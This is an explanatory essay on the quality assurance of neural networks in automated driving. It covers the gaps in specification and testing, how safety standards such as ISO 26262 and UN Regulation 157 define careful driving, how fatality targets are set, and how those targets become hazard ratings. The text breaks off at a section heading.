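# Quality assurance of deep neural networks in autonomous driving

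## Why neural networks do not fit ordinary car software quality assurance

Quality assurance is the work of showing that a product does what it should, before it goes on sale and while people use it. For car software, this has long meant writing down what each piece must do, then building and testing the piece against that description. An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task, within stated conditions, while it is active. It depends on deep neural networks, which nobody builds in this way. They are programs with many layers of adjustable numbers whose values come from training on examples. They turn sensor data into a description of the people, vehicles and lanes around the car, and in a growing number of systems they also choose its path.

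Engineers use neural networks despite their poor fit with ordinary quality assurance because the networks work so well. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, a review of safety research for the Swedish car industry, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) recall that the best image-recognition networks matched human accuracy at classifying pictures after about five years of development. No set of hand-written rules for recognising pedestrians had come close. However, tools designed to check hand-written rules have little to check in a neural network.

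### From camera image to brake pedal

A car's forward-facing camera captures a woman with a pushchair waiting at the kerb of a city street. The computer receives the frame as a grid of numbers giving the colour of each pixel. A modular system processes the frame in a series of separate stages, which *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception combines the pixels with laser and radar measurements to produce a list of objects, typically with a box around each one and a class label such as "pedestrian". Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds, including whether the woman will step out. Planning picks a trajectory that keeps clear of those positions, and control converts it into steering, throttle and braking.

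Each hand-over between stages loses information. A box and a label leave out the pushchair and where the woman is looking, and Kapse notes that later stages could have used such context. Errors also pass from one stage to the next. If perception misses the woman, prediction cannot forecast her movement, and the planner may route the car through the space she occupies because she is not on its list. But an engineer can later check the recorded outputs to find the stage that first missed her.

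An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one trained model that goes from sensor data to driving decisions. An early example, the 1989 research vehicle ALVINN, steered without a definition of a road edge in any part of the system. It fed a camera image of 30 by 32 points and a laser range image of 8 by 32 points through a single hidden layer of 29 units to an output that coded how sharply to turn.

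*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) finds that many influential end-to-end systems still contain object lists or maps of occupied space. They count as end-to-end because engineers train all the parts together towards the final driving plan. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes such a design for a robotaxi. One component fuses camera, laser and radar data into objects and dense numerical codes. A second, trained with Google's Gemini model, handles unusual scenes such as a vehicle on fire. A decoder then predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. Tesla replaced its older code with an end-to-end architecture, although Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* argues that the usual contrast between the two companies is exaggerated.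 *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) treats the modular pipeline as a declining strategy. Its decline would matter for assurance because most of the methods below assume a perception stage that engineers can test separately.

### Training, testing and counting mistakes

To train a pedestrian detector, engineers collect images in which people have labelled every pedestrian. A formula called the loss measures the gap between the network's output and those labels as one number. The training program then adjusts every parameter to lower the loss, and repeats this across the whole data set many times. A large network may have hundreds of millions of parameters. The loss is a poor measure of danger. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, all engineers at the German supplier Bosch, point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024) that the standard formula takes no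 account of which confusions matter, though labelling a person as road is far worse than labelling a bus as a truck.

Engineers hold back part of the data for testing, because a network can do well on its training images and badly on new ones. This separation is easily spoiled when neighbouring frames of one video are split between the training and test sets. The frames are almost identical, so the test result comes out too high.

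Suppose the test images contain 1,000 pedestrians. The detector draws 950 boxes, and 900 of them match real pedestrians, which leaves 100 misses (false negatives) and 50 false alarms (false positives). Recall, the share of real pedestrians found, is 900/1,000, or 90%. Precision, the share of boxes that are correct, is 900/950, or about 95%. Each box has a confidence score, and the system discards boxes that score below a threshold set by engineers. With a lower threshold, the same detector might find 960 pedestrians but raise 240 false alarms, increasing recall to 96% and reducing precision to 80%. Both kinds of error can injure someone. Borg and colleagues analysed a camera that detects animals on the road, where a miss risks a collision with the animal and a false alarm risks emergency braking and a rear-end collision.

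The average can also hide poor performance in the conditions that matter. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 pedestrians appear by day and 100 at night. A detector that finds 855 by day and 45 at night still scores 90% overall, but it misses more than half the pedestrians at night. Abrecht and colleagues similarly object that ordinary scores give a distant pedestrian the same weight as one just ahead of the car.

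A network's confidence score is also easily mistaken for the probability that its answer is right. A common method, softmax, takes a raw score *z* for each class, computes e to the power *z*, and divides by the total over all classes. Raw scores of 4 for "pedestrian", 1 for "vehicle" and 0 for "background" give 54.6/(54.6 + 2.7 + 1), or 0.94, for "pedestrian". But the scores always add up to 1 over the listed classes, even when the object belongs to none of them. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooter riders, whom an older detector would generally label as pedestrians. They add that the scores usually need correcting before they match observed error rates, and that the correction works less well on data unlike the training set.

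### Where the V-model breaks

Car makers commonly organise development as a V. Engineers work down the left arm, breaking a vehicle-level need into requirements for each subsystem and then for each unit of software, which they design and write. They then work up the right arm, testing each unit against its design, each subsystem against its requirements and the vehicle against the original need. Every requirement is linked to a piece of design and to a test, and an auditor can follow the links in either direction. ISO 26262, the industry's functional safety standard, prescribes reviews and tests that rely on code being traceable in this way.

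An emergency brake fits the scheme well if its rule is "brake fully if the time to collision falls below a set value", because a reviewer can read the line of code and a tester can try values on either side of the limit. The requirement "detect pedestrians" differs from this rule at every point of the V. On the left arm, it is hard to break down because pedestrians may be old or young, carry bags or walk under umbrellas, and nobody can list all the kinds the function covers. At the bottom, nobody wrote the parameters from a design, and a reviewer who opens the file finds only numbers.

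In the testing phase, the usual measure of thoroughness, the share of possible paths through the code that tests have run, is meaningless for a neural network. Kuwajima and Ishikawa (2019) observe in *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* that a network has a single independent path, so the standard complexity score is a constant. A test with one image of an empty road would run practically all the code but reveal almost nothing about the network's reliability. Retraining to fix one fault can also change parameters throughout the network, a problem engineers call "Change Anything Change Everything", and the old test results then no longer apply.

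In six workshops with Swedish car and truck engineers, Borg and colleagues collected questions about ISO 26262 that nobody present could answer. One was whether a misclassification might count as a hardware failure, for which the standard has target rates. But random hardware faults occur regardless of the scene, whereas a network that misses one person in dark clothing at dusk will probably miss the next one too.

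### The DENSO diagnosis

Three engineers at DENSO, a Japanese maker of car parts, tried to put these troubles in order. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2018), in *Open Problems in Engineering and Quality Assurance of Safety Critical Machine Learning*, sorted them by level of the system and step of development. A longer version, Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, reduced the network's part in them to four missing properties:

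- a requirements specification, meaning a statement of what the network must do and under what conditions
- a design specification, since training sets the parameters and no engineer chooses them
- interpretability, because people can observe the calculations without learning why the output came out as it did
- robustness, because a slight change to the input can change the output drastically

The proposed remedy for the first two problems is to treat data as specification. The test data serve as the requirements, so engineers decide in advance which conditions the car will meet and how often, then collect images in those proportions instead of splitting the data they already have. The training data serve as the design, together with a record of the settings and random seeds needed to repeat the training.

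The 2019 paper gives a small example of this. Fine days make up 40% of the test data, fine nights 30%, rainy days 20% and rainy nights 10%. By day the network must label 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles correctly, and by night 85% of each. These figures have the form of a requirement, and engineers can check a network against them. However, they are only illustrations, and nothing connects 90% with a tolerable number of people hit. The example's table also has just two possible outputs, pedestrian and vehicle, which add up to 100%, so it has no column for pedestrians the network fails to detect.

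Kuwajima and colleagues examined whether the four gaps undermine quality measurement itself or are only an inconvenience. They went through SQuaRE, the ISO/IEC 25000 family of software quality standards, which builds its measures from countable elements. For example, functional correctness is 1 − A/B, where A is the number of incorrect functions and B is the number of functions considered. They checked 366 such elements against each of the four missing properties, 1,464 combinations in all, and found 20 conflicts. The missing requirements specification accounts for eight of these, missing robustness for seven, opacity for three, and the missing design specification for two.

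Only 20 of the 1,464 items are affected, but they include functional correctness, which is hard to measure for two reasons. Without a specification, nobody can say how many functions "detect pedestrians" contains, and if a slight disturbance changes the network's answer, the count of how many of them work correctly isn't stable either. Mean time between failures is also unreliable, because a rare failure may not occur during the test period, which makes the estimate too high. Redundancy doesn't help if the second network has the same blind spots as the first.

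The finding that missing requirements and missing robustness do the most damage comes from a count that weights every element equally. The count measures how much of one standard stops working, so it cannot rank the four gaps by the harm they cause on the road. None of the 21 elements under SQuaRE's heading "freedom from risk" was on the list, presumably because one can count injuries and losses in use whatever kind of software caused them.

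Both DENSO papers rest on the claim that people will accept safety-critical systems of this kind only if engineers develop common frameworks for them, with shared quality measures and standard processes. The 2019 paper argues that if each company follows its own process, an outside body has to judge each one case by case, and the company must either risk being misunderstood or reveal its secrets. This is a sensible explanation of why trust is harder to establish without a shared standard. However, neither paper offers evidence on how the public decides, and a good safety record might persuade people even where no such standard exists. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) relies on the company's own crash data and readiness framework. Whether engineers can write a shared standard for a trained network is therefore a separate question from whether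 public acceptance depends on it.

### Other engineers' lists

The Bosch list by Abrecht and colleagues covers many of the same problems as the DENSO diagnosis but divides them differently, into fourteen safety concerns in four groups. The right-hand column gives the nearest DENSO item.

| Source of the concern | Bosch's concerns | Nearest DENSO gap |
|---|---|---|
| The open road | Operating conditions too complex to specify fully; data that do not cover them; change over time | Requirements specification |
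| Data preparation | Leakage between data sets; poor labels; bias; mismatch between development data and the road | Design specification, in part |
| The network | Side effects of modelling choices; unreliable uncertainty estimates; brittleness; incomprehensibility | Robustness and interpretability |
| Evaluation | Intention, specification and behaviour that diverge; scores that ignore safety; unknown output in rare cases | Requirements and design specification; robustness |

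Abrecht and colleagues link each concern to a chain of causes taken from ISO 21448, the standard for systems that perform inadequately without being broken. For example, a car may meet a new stop sign that its network was never trained on. If the network misreads the sign, the car may fail to stop, but no harm follows if the network mistakes it for another sign that also orders a stop. The chain adds to the DENSO diagnosis, which lists properties that networks lack, by showing when a missing property leads to a hazard and where engineers might interrupt the process.

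DENSO and Bosch disagree about the lack of a detailed specification for neural networks. Kuwajima and colleagues at DENSO treat it as a defect to remedy, at least indirectly. Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch call it a virtue, since engineers use networks precisely for tasks that they cannot specify in detail. They also doubt that anyone could list every relevant property of the road environment. Kuwajima and colleagues partly agree, conceding that written requirements will stay incomplete and that example data must cover the rest. Still, the Bosch position is more convincing on one point. By Bosch's own account, six of the fourteen concerns in the table, those in the first and last groups, apply to any component of an automated driving system, including a hand-written detector, which would face the same road environment that cannot be fully defined.

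The Swedish evidence comes from a wider group. Besides holding workshops, Borg and colleagues surveyed 49 practitioners in the summer of 2017, including 20 from the car industry and 14 from aerospace. Robustness stood out, with 29 calling it extremely important, and only 10 thought their organisation was well prepared to verify safety-critical machine learning. These figures deserve little weight because the survey used a convenience sample and no respondent claimed to be an expert in machine learning. Workshop participants tended to use "robust" to mean something one can trust, which no test can measure. None of the solutions proposed in the 64 papers the team reviewed dealt with requirements specification, the largest gap in DENSO's count.

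### What remains in current systems

Most of the progress on specification has been in published standards. ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) extends the SQuaRE quality model to AI systems. It adds robustness and transparency and treats a certain rate of error as normal. A second edition is in draft at ISO. The standard defines terms for stating requirements, but users must set the required values themselves. ISO/PAS 8800 now covers safety and AI in road vehicles, and Abrecht and colleagues count it among the documents that their earlier list inspired. These standards do not make it possible to list every situation a car may meet. Waymo, after more than 200 million miles without a human driver, says that finding every edge case on the road is impossible.

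Neural networks are still brittle, and their confidence estimates are still unreliable. Guan and colleagues warn that these estimates can be poorly calibrated when conditions differ from the training data, and that tests of rare events remain incomplete.

End-to-end training has widened two of DENSO's gaps. A pure end-to-end system has no separate pedestrian detector for which an engineer could set a recall requirement, and no separate stages to check for the error when the car does something wrong. Regulators also worry about the difficulty of locating errors. The Bosch list does not cover such systems. Designs that keep readable object lists, such as Waymo's, recover only part of what was lost, because correct intermediate outputs do not guarantee a safe action, as Guan and colleagues point out.

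Waymo uses a separate onboard layer to check every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026) that even the best models still hallucinate and that there is no chance to reload in a moving car. He was speaking about competitors' designs, so he had an interest in making this point. In 2018, DENSO similarly advised enclosing learned models in rule-based safeguards. Waymo describes its layer as AI-based, however, so the questions about specification and testing also apply to it.

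According to Guan and colleagues, mathematical proof is much less developed than benchmark testing for end-to-end driving models, and the public evidence for these models' safety consists mostly of benchmark scores. Companies may have better evidence internally, since published research probably under-represents industry's validation work.

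## Choosing the level of safety that society will accept

A target such as DENSO's, to label 90% of pedestrians correctly by day, means little until somebody decides how much harm from automated cars is tolerable. ISO 26262, the car industry's main safety standard, leaves that decision open. It defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, meaning risk judged to be "unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". Engineers can estimate how often a system will hurt people and how badly, but they cannot test the system to find out how much harm society will accept, so that limit has to come from outside the standard.

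Connected Automated Driving's *Unreasonable risk* (2025), a glossary entry from a European research project, keeps the ISO wording as background but puts a more measurable definition first. It defines risk as unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations within the operational design domain (ODD), which is the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which an ADS is designed to work. This definition contains a moral judgment, because a car exactly as dangerous as a human-driven one would pass. It also does not specify which human driver to use for the comparison.

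### What each benchmark permits

In 2017 an ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry, under the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, published 20 rules for automated driving. Under one of them, licensing such systems is unjustifiable unless they are expected to cause less harm than human driving, a condition known as a positive risk balance. The commission meant this condition as a minimum. On its own, it would permit a car that prevents 100 deaths and causes 90 new ones, but the same rule puts the protection of individuals ahead of utilitarian calculation, and another forbids those who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who did not help create them.

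An automated car that matches the average driver could still be more dangerous than most drivers, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. Suppose nine out of ten drivers have 0.5 crashes each over some period and the tenth has 5.5. The average is one crash, so an automated car that matched it would crash twice as often as nine of the ten drivers.

The competent and careful human driver is a stricter benchmark. British criminal law uses the phrase too. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. A court applying that test looks at what the driver did on the occasion in question, and a good record is no defence. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines this idea with the German one. Ministers must write safety principles that aim to make authorised vehicles at least as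 safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without those vehicles.

The UN rules of 2026 use the same benchmark. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), their central principle is that the system must pose no unreasonable safety risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful person. The UN's vehicle forum approved the rules in June 2026, but countries have six months from 30 July to object to the version that governs vehicle approval (United Nations, 2026). Under this benchmark, a crash that no careful person could have avoided is acceptable, but running a red light is not, even if that would reduce crashes elsewhere.

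A fourth approach, from British workplace law, is to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable. A company must keep adding safety measures until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. There is no fixed target, so a high risk can be acceptable where reducing it is very expensive, but a company cannot stop at matching human drivers while cheap improvements remain.

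### Turning a careful driver into numbers

Careful driving must be defined in numbers before a computer can test for it. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) does this for automated lane keeping systems, which drive at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. These systems must not cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. An annex offers simulated drivers as guidance on what "preventable" means in three situations: another car cuts in, a car ahead swerves out of the lane to reveal a slower one, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. If the simulated driver avoids the collision, the collision counts as preventable and the system must avoid it too.

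The first simulated driver works as follows when a car cuts in:

1. The other car may wander up to 0.375 m from the centre of its lane without causing a reaction.
2. Once it goes further, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking.
3. The driver brakes only if the time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, is below 2 seconds.
4. Braking force rises over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s², and stays there.

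Suppose the automated car is travelling at 100 km/h and another car moves into its lane at a steady 70 km/h. The gap closes at 8.33 metres per second at first. It shrinks by 9.6 m before braking starts, by 4.5 m while the braking force builds up, and by 2.4 m before the two speeds match, so the simulated driver needs a gap of about 16.5 m to avoid a collision. If the other car starts its move 20 m ahead, the collision is preventable. If it starts 12 m ahead, the simulated driver crashes, so the automated system is allowed to crash as well.

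These constants determine what counts as the manufacturer's responsibility and what counts as bad luck. Adding half a second to the reaction time would move the threshold in this example from 16.5 m to nearly 21 m, making every cut-in between those distances excusable.

The regulation includes a second simulated driver, the Fuzzy Safety Model, which predicts both cars' paths and brakes in proportion to the danger. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) lists its settings, including a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of 4 m/s² and maximum braking of 6 m/s². A separate paragraph of the regulation sets a simple time-to-collision limit. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) models that limit as a driver who reacts in 0.35 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², so the regulation contains three standards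 of adequate driving with different reaction times.

Both simulated drivers in the annex can only brake, so a crash that a person would avoid by steering may count as unpreventable. They also always see the other car, and neither has to notice a child between parked vehicles, give way at a junction or judge whether someone at the kerb is about to step out. A city car needs a neural network most for these tasks.

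The models also have problems in the situations they do cover. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both against 38 real near-crashes from a large American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each one, a slower car cut in abruptly and the volunteer braked in time. The researchers reconstructed the other car's path from video and replaced the volunteer's braking with each model's response. If the simulated driver did not react at all, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

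The first model reacted in 34 of the events. It braked later than the volunteer in 27 of them, and its median delay across the 34 was half a second. It crashed in three events where the volunteer did not, all involving a car moving sideways fast. The model reacts only after the car crosses a fixed line, and always at the same pace, however urgent the situation. The Fuzzy Safety Model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the volunteer in 28 of 38 events, by more than two seconds in five of them. It once braked for a car two lanes away.

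The sample is small and leaves out drivers who steered to safety. But two thirds of the volunteers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues think they were more like average or slightly worse drivers than careful ones, so a model of a careful driver should have outperformed them. A manufacturer that relied on the first model could win approval for a car that crashes where ordinary young drivers did not. The second model has the opposite problem, since using it may mean requiring a car to avoid collisions that no human could.

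### What the 2026 rules leave to the manufacturer

The 2026 rules extend the benchmark from motorways to automated driving in general. According to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the US law firm Sidley, the draft global regulation sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. Instead, the manufacturer makes a structured argument that its system is free from unreasonable risk.

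Guidance on interpreting the benchmark is still in draft. A British proposal of May 2026, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), would have manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the careful-driver level, allowing for national differences. They could compare their system with a reference driver, as Regulation 157 does, or base their case on the system's behaviour. A related text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* adds that no approach is presumed better and that manufacturers may use more than one. The UN forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

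Given how the two simulated drivers performed, it is reasonable not to impose one formula on every street. But this lets two companies meet the same regulatory requirement with different amounts of risk.

### Asking people how safe is safe enough

If the standard appeals to society's moral concepts, an obvious step is to survey the public. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in China. Respondents said whether they would accept the risk in scenarios with different frequencies of traffic harm, some about self-driving cars and some about human drivers. The researchers fitted a curve to each set of answers and compared the risks that the same share of people accepted. By this measure, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones.

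Liu, Yang and Xu also used the same answers to estimate the risk that half the respondents would find broadly acceptable, and it was about a hundredth of the current traffic risk. This limit is more than 20 times stricter than the previous one. The answers support both, so whoever interprets the curve has to choose between them.

*How safe is safe enough? Psychological mechanisms underlying extreme safety demands for self-driving cars* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) reports three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants in total. Participants were reluctant to adopt automated cars unless they met extremely high safety standards. The researchers attribute this reluctance to two biases, people's distrust of algorithms and their belief that they drive better than average. They treat both as obstacles to a technology that could save lives.

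The second bias is partly defensible. In the ten-driver example above, nine people are right to say they are safer than the average, and they would be less safe in a car that only matched it. If they demanded a car twice as safe as the average, they would be asking not to be made less safe by switching.

More recent American surveys measured support for rules instead of acceptable levels of risk. Consumer Reports (2026), a nonprofit that tests products and campaigns for consumers, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,130 US adults in December 2024. Of these, 68% wanted stricter safety standards for automated vehicles than for ordinary ones, and 3% wanted looser ones. A further question covered a "vision test" to show that the car detects people and objects as well as a human driver would, which 59% strongly supported and another 20% somewhat supported. In a second survey, of 2,228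 adults in January 2026, 89% said companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators.

"Stricter" could mean 10% safer or a hundred times safer, and a respondent gives up nothing by asking for it. None of these questions mentioned that a stricter standard might delay the cars and leave human drivers on the road for longer. What people will accept also depends on whether they chose the risk. Chauncey Starr, an American engineer, estimated in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969) that the public tolerates roughly a thousand times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones. Waymo's passengers choose to ride, which is some evidence of the risk they accept for themselves but not of the risk that pedestrians crossing in front of the car would accept.

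Stated preferences therefore cannot determine a numerical safety level. But across two countries and very different questions, they show that most people want automated cars to be clearly safer than human drivers. A regulator who required automated cars only to match human drivers in safety would be going against all of this evidence.

### From the fatality rate to a target

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) made an early estimate of 39,345 road deaths in 2024, or 1.20 for every 100 million miles driven. Dividing that rate gives the safety targets.

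| Target | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles per death | Yearly deaths if all US driving met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to human driving | 1.20 | 83 million | about 39,300 |
| Twice as safe | 0.60 | 167 million | about 19,700 |
| Five times as safe | 0.24 | 417 million | about 7,900 |

The hundredfold reduction from the Chinese survey would mean 0.012 deaths per 100 million miles, or one death in more than 8 billion miles. Even the rate in the middle row is hard to verify, since a test fleet would have to drive an enormous distance.

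The baseline must be chosen as carefully as the multiple. NHTSA's figure covers motorcycles, lorries and thirty-year-old cars on every kind of road, so a new robotaxi that stays on slow city streets should beat it even without driving especially well. A fair comparison uses human crashes in similar vehicles on the same streets. A target should also state the year of its baseline, because the rate changes. In the first half of 2025, NHTSA's estimate fell to 1.06, which lowered the "twice as safe" target from 0.60 to 0.53.

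A benchmark based on careful drivers should exclude drunk driving. About 30% of US road deaths in 2023 occurred in crashes that involved a drunk driver. If drunk drivers cover only a small share of the miles, removing the same share of deaths from the 2024 rate lowers it from 1.20 to roughly 0.84 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles. The careful-driver benchmark is therefore about 30% stricter than the average, before any allowance for speeding or phone use.

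The reasonably practicable test instead applies to each safety measure separately. Suppose an automated car drives 150,000 miles in its life and is as safe as the average car. The expected number of deaths in crashes involving it is 0.0018. An extra sensor that prevents a tenth of them saves 0.00018 deaths per car. If a regulator values a prevented death at $13 million, close to the figure that the US Department of Transportation uses, the sensor is worth $2,340, and a company that could fit it for $500 would have to do so. In a car that is already five times as safe, the same sensor is worth $468. The company would probably still have to fit it, because $500 is not grossly disproportionate to $468, but it could refuse if the sensor cost $5,000.

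### Whether to release the cars early

While society waits for safer automated cars, people continue to drive themselves. In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves (2017), of the research organisation RAND, compared releasing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They considered hundreds of possible futures, which differed in how fast the cars spread and improved. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of these futures over the short term and in all of them over the long term, sometimes hundreds of thousands more.

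A simplified version shows why. Assume that 40,000 people die on the roads each year and that automated cars drive a tenth of all miles, which would otherwise account for 4,000 of the deaths. Cars that are 10% safer would save 400 people a year. If cars that are 90% safer will arrive in five years either way, releasing the weaker ones now would save 2,000 people in the meantime. Early release is worse than waiting only if it sets back the safer cars. If a crash turned the public against the technology, the cars were taken off the road, and the 90% version arrived a year late, the delay would lead to 3,600 more deaths. Early release would then result in 1,600 more deaths overall than waiting.

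So the argument depends on the public still trusting the cars after the early crashes. It also assumes that someone can tell whether a car is 10% safer or 10% more dangerous before it has driven very far, and differences that small are the hardest to detect.

Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, objects to using the average as the measure of safety. He argues in his book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022), and in later work with the law professor William Widen, that a good overall record can conceal harm that society does not accept, such as a shift of risk from one group to another. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths, including 18 pedestrians, which is roughly the American proportion, and automated cars on the same roads cause 77 deaths, including 27 pedestrians. Total deaths have fallen by 23%, but pedestrian deaths have risen by half. The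 people inside the cars are safer at the expense of people who never agreed to take part, which the German commission's rules also forbid.

Koopman's other example is negligence. A human driver who runs a red light and kills someone cannot defend themselves by saying that they have driven safely for 20 years, or that drivers like them save lives overall. Koopman and Widen see no reason why a company should be able to use that defense for a computer driver.

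Neither point refutes RAND's calculations. If only the total number of deaths matters, early release is better in most of the futures that Kalra and Groves modelled. Koopman argues that other things matter too, and existing law supports his view, since it has never let drivers offset the people they injure against the people they spare. A regulator can combine the two positions by permitting cars that are modestly better than human drivers, on condition that no group of road users is worse off and that the cars do not drive in ways that would be considered careless in a person. These conditions will delay some cars, and some people will die as a result, which supporters of the conditions should acknowledge.

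An engineer who needs a defensible safety level today can combine three requirements. The first is a limit on the overall rate of serious harm, set relative to human driving in the same places in a stated year, with separate limits for pedestrians and cyclists. The second is a list of situations in which the car must not crash because a careful driver would not. The third is that the company keep adding safety measures until their cost becomes grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Critics could still dispute the numbers, but they could identify which one they disagreed with.

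### Who should set the level

Engineers know what level of safety is achievable and what it costs. This gives them no special authority to decide how many pedestrian deaths a city should accept, and those who work for manufacturers have a stake in the answer. The public has that authority, but surveys show that people cannot give a number when asked. The decision therefore falls to legislators and regulators, who so far have mostly described the required level of safety in words instead of setting a number.

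In January, NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) invited views on the UN's draft global regulation. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents the makers of most cars sold in the United States, replied that the careful-driver benchmark lacks objective measurement criteria and that writing it into law now would be premature. Consumer Reports, which rarely agrees with the industry on regulation, also called the benchmark insufficient without objective criteria.

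The Alliance for Automotive Innovation and Consumer Reports disagree about the remedy. The Alliance wants measurable tests for specific scenarios, and would replace absolute duties, such as never causing a collision, with a standard of unreasonable risk. But unreasonable risk is also undefined, and is at least as hard to measure as careful driving. Consumer Reports wants independent experts or the agency itself to assess the manufacturer's evidence, because otherwise the company alone decides whether its car is safe enough. It also wants states and cities to keep a say. In its 2024 survey, 52% of adults thought their local government should keep the power to decide whether and how automated vehicles use local roads, and 21% thought it should not.

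Britain has the most sensible division of labour so far. Parliament chose the benchmark, and ministers must consult industry, road users and safety groups before defining it in detail in the safety principles. Engineers then have to show that a car meets it. The United States is moving more slowly. According to a UN working paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, NHTSA is collecting comments until 31 July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may cover safety cases.

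Until a public body publishes figures, the public standard for an automated car is only a general description, such as "careful", and each manufacturer proposes the numbers that define it. An approval authority can reject a manufacturer's definition, but it would need its own definition to do so consistently.

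## Turning the accepted level into requirements for the network and its data

A limit on pedestrian deaths applies to a fleet of cars over hundreds of millions of miles. The engineers who train a pedestrian detector need a limit they can check before the first car is sold, such as how many people the detector may miss, at what distance and in what weather. Engineers usually derive the second limit from the first using hazard analysis and risk assessment, a procedure in ISO 26262. They work out what could go wrong with the whole vehicle, how bad that would be, and which parts have to prevent it.

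### From hazard to safety goal

Suppose a company is building a robotaxi. Its engineers first define the ODD as city streets with speed limits up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in dry weather and rain but not in snow. Because the ODD excludes snow, the detector need not recognise people in snow, but there is a new requirement that the car notice when snow begins to fall and stop driving.

Next, the engineers list the hazards. Pedestrian detection has two main ones. The car may fail to brake for somebody in its path, or it may brake hard for nobody ("ghost braking") and the car behind may run into it. The engineers rate each hazard on three scales:

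- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain).
- Exposure runs from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability). It measures how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would do harm, and ignores how often the failure happens.
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). It measures whether the driver or other people could still prevent the harm.

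The three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a grade from A to D that sets how strictly engineers must develop the function. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standard's table, which amounts to adding the digits in the three ratings. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Lower totals give QM (quality management), which means that ordinary quality assurance is enough.

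Plausible ratings for the two hazards would be as follows.

| Hazard | With a driver supervising | Without a driver |
|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrian | S3 + E4 + C1 = 8, ASIL B | S3 + E4 + C3 = 10, ASIL D |
| Ghost braking | S2 + E4 + C3 = 9, ASIL C | S2 + E4 + C3 = 9, ASIL C |

With a driver on board, ghost braking gets a stricter grade than a missed pedestrian, because the driver can brake for the pedestrian but cannot undo a sudden stop. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, judged controllability the same way for SMIRK, an open-source emergency brake that runs in a simulator. Without a driver, the missed pedestrian rises two grades and becomes the more serious hazard.

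The engineers then write a safety goal, such as "the car shall not hit a pedestrian because it failed to detect them". The goal inherits ASIL D, and the engineers divide the goal into requirements for the camera, the network, the planner and the brakes. For ASIL D, ISO 26262 limits dangerous random hardware failures to fewer than one in 100 million hours, but it sets no limit on how often a network that works as trained may miss a pedestrian.

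*The Quantitative Risk Norm*, by Warg, Skoglund and colleagues, proposes a version of hazard analysis for automated driving that fills this gap. Each class of harm has a maximum frequency, which engineers divide among types of incident, and the resulting limits become the safety goals. Suppose a regulator wants half the American rate of pedestrian deaths, or about one per 930 million miles. If a robotaxi has to brake for a pedestrian once every 1,000 miles, that distance includes about 930,000 such encounters. If one in four failures to brake kills, the robotaxi can fail in about four of them, or once in about 230,000. The braking frequency and the share of failures that kill are guesses, which a company would replace with measurements from its own city. The allowance also has to cover failures of the planner and the brakes, so the detector's share would be smaller.

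### Which standard covers which failure

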